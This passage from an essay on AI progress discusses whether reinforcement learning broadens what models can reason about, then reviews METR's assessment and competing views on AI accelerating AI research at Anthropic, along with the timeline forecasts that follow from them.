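| Attempts per problem | Base model solves | Trained model solves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 48 |
| 10 | 36 | 60 |
| 22 | 61 | 60 |
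| 100 | 89 | 60 |

The trained model is far more useful, but training has narrowed the range of problems it can ever solve. Yue and colleagues also found that the base models could already produce the reasoning that the trained models used. However, they found that distillation, which trains a model on the written reasoning of a stronger one, did add new patterns of reasoning.

However, success after many attempts isn't quite the same as ability. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. Lucky guesses are much less likely in code. Calling a line of reasoning "already there" is also problematic, because a language model assigns some tiny probability to almost any text. If the base model would need a trillion attempts to find a proof and the trained model needs ten, the training has added something that matters in practice.

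The dispute is still open. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite for curriculum training, which moves from easier problems to harder ones. The order could plausibly matter because a model with a one-in-a-million chance of solving a hard problem will almost certainly fail all of 1,000 attempts and learn nothing from them. Practice on easier problems might raise that chance to one in a hundred, and then some attempts at the hard problem would earn rewards.

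GPT-5.6 Sol's proof of the cycle double cover conjecture also suggests that training after pretraining can take models far beyond what anyone could get from a pretrained model in practice. The proof doesn't establish what caused the improvement, because OpenAI hasn't shown how the base model would do with a huge number of attempts.

### AI that speeds up AI research

New methods might also arrive faster than before, if AI helps to find them. If more capable AI makes research faster, the growth rate isn't constant, as it is in an exponential, but rises with capability, y, as in

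dy/dt = ky^(1+ε)

where ε measures the strength of the feedback. Suppose y starts at 1, ε is 0.5 and k is 0.69 per year. The first doubling then takes about ten months, the second seven and the third five. The formula reaches infinity after less than three years, which can't happen, so some limit would have to take over first.

The best evidence on whether this has begun is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks on data about Anthropic's released and unreleased models, training compute and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, although other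 causes probably mattered more in late 2025. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

The public part of the case relies on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) gives the slope of METR's trend line, which is the rate since October 2025. Dividing that slope by 1.9, METR's estimate of the acceleration, gives the earlier rate.

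| Index | Period | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, all companies | before April 2024 | about 8 |
| ECI, all companies | since April 2024 | about 15 |
| Anthropic's index, Anthropic only | March 2024 to October 2025 | about 15 |
| Anthropic's index, Anthropic only | since October 2025 | about 29 |

METR wouldn't be surprised by any acceleration between 1.3-fold and 3-fold. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) finds METR's conclusion unsurprising but concedes that the public models alone could fit a single jump with Claude Mythos and no change in the rate of progress. That explanation is hard to defend once the internal models are included. When dprkay drew separate lines through the same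 points, a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep fitted well.

Progress has continued at about the new rate since METR finished. *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (2026) points out that Kaplan's December article mentions an internal model that scores 186.3 on Anthropic's index, compared with 179.4 for the best public model, Claude Fable 5.2. A commenter there calculates that Anthropic's best internal score rose 4.5 points in about two months, or 27 points a year.

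METR's claim about the *cause* is harder to check, because Anthropic redacted the reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI. METR has some independence. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it free access to their models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also says it is plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by July.

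### How much faster would researchers have to work?

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the pace of research, and Cotra (2026) works out how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence.

A model's effective compute is its training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, so their growth rates add. If each supplies half of normal progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall growth rate. If algorithms supply two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty about METR's estimate, Cotra uses a range of two to three.

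Cotra also assumes that labor and compute for experiments matter equally, so the speed of algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of labor. Researchers would then have to work four to nine times as fast. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she raises her estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because people are bad at judging their own productivity and Cotra's figure depends heavily on the square root. If experiments were a strict bottleneck, even infinitely fast researchers couldn't double the pace. Other measures of output are no more reliable. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

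Evidence from other companies is mixed. Grendel1209 argues that the nearly flat number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI should count against METR's conclusion, because OpenAI's models aren't far behind Anthropic's. In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. But in an interview published on November 29, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, The News International reported. His remark is weaker evidence than the measured index, but the index might not yet reflect the latest work.

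### One jump per company?

nostalgebraist offers an explanation for Anthropic's acceleration that doesn't need AI researchers at all. The doubling of the ECI's pace in 2024 came from OpenAI's reasoning models, while Anthropic's progress doubled in speed only in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with the first doubling, because they weren't good enough then. So the second might simply be the same effect of large-scale reasoning training, which reached Anthropic a year later.

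The pattern across the industry fits this account. Each company has sped up once, and each "became the frontier" after doing so. The frontier itself hasn't sped up twice, to four times its original rate. If this account is right, Anthropic has moved onto a steeper part of a logistic curve that OpenAI reached first, and its progress should slow once it has scaled up reinforcement learning as far as it can afford.

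Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so nostalgebraist's explanation works only if Anthropic took most of a year to go from adopting the method to using it at full scale. METR also saw Anthropic's data on reinforcement learning and still thought AI assistance was the main reason for the current pace. But METR allows that other factors mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and outsiders can't see why it thinks AI assistance later became the main one. Nostalgebraist's explanation is therefore a serious alternative to METR's for why the acceleration began, but a weaker one for why it continued.

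The two accounts predict different paths for Anthropic's rate in 2027. With a one-off change in method, the rate should hold steady at first and then fall, whereas feedback from AI research should keep it rising. The rate of 27 points a year between September and November looks steady, but two months is too short to tell the two accounts apart.

### Is the feedback strong enough?

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that AI already helps to improve AI but argues that the feedback is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself. His main reason is diminishing returns, since each further step in capability takes exponentially more resources and good ideas get harder to find. Progress may therefore need better AI just to keep its present pace. He also relies on OpenAI's internal data, in which horizons on real work were far shorter than the benchmarks implied.

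A simple model shows what "sustain itself" means. Suppose every point of progress on a capability index makes AI good enough at research to bring r further points. Ten points of progress from other causes, such as more chips, then lead to

10 × (1 + r + r² + …) = 10/(1 − r)

points in all, as long as r is below 1. If Naam's estimate means that r is between 0.1 and 0.2, the ten points become 11 to 12.5. At r = 1, the total has no limit and progress no longer needs an outside push.

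The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, calculates from METR's report that AI is now making progress 1.7 times as fast. In this model that corresponds to an r of about 0.4, which is two to four times Naam's estimate but less than half of what a self-sustaining loop requires. Naam published in September, before METR's assessment, and acknowledged that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be doing the same.

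The main reply to Naam is that r isn't constant. AI can take over more research tasks as it improves, so measuring r while people still do much of the work underestimates its later value. Cotra agrees that ideas get harder to find, and her estimate of a tenfold speed-up already allows for that, but she thinks the help from AI could grow faster than the difficulty. Naam's conclusion depends on r staying low even as AI takes over more of the work, while his opponents' depends on r continuing to rise quickly. There are only a few months of data on either assumption.

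The economist Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, is agnostic about the explosion and doubts that it matters much. He expects AI to become far better than humans at most things either way. Steady exponential or even linear progress on an index could produce broad abstract reasoning without runaway feedback.

### Forecasts that follow from these views

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's November forecast, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. They define this as AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

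They used several methods to date the superhuman AI researcher.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that Anthropic's staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks AI does | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
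| Use the group's full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

These dates are close together partly because the methods share much of their evidence, most of it from Anthropic. Before METR's report, even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. The group trusted METR's estimate over its model and kept only the simulated runs that agreed with the estimate. The forecast therefore depends on whether METR measured the acceleration correctly and whether AI caused most of it. If nostalgebraist is right about the cause, the main reason for the new dates disappears. The forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows development much.

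Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects a longer wait. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published on November 27 as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. The AI Futures Project's forecast differs from his over whether automated researchers can make progress quickly without a matching increase in experiments, chips and real-world data. If they can't, spending and hardware will limit the speed-up at Anthropic.

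The Forecasting Research Institute polled experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting world events) in April and May for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. Both dates assume that it will happen this century, and the panel answered months before METR's assessment. Because the question covers every such occupation, a single one in which AI learns slowly, perhaps for lack of a way to check its work, would delay the date.
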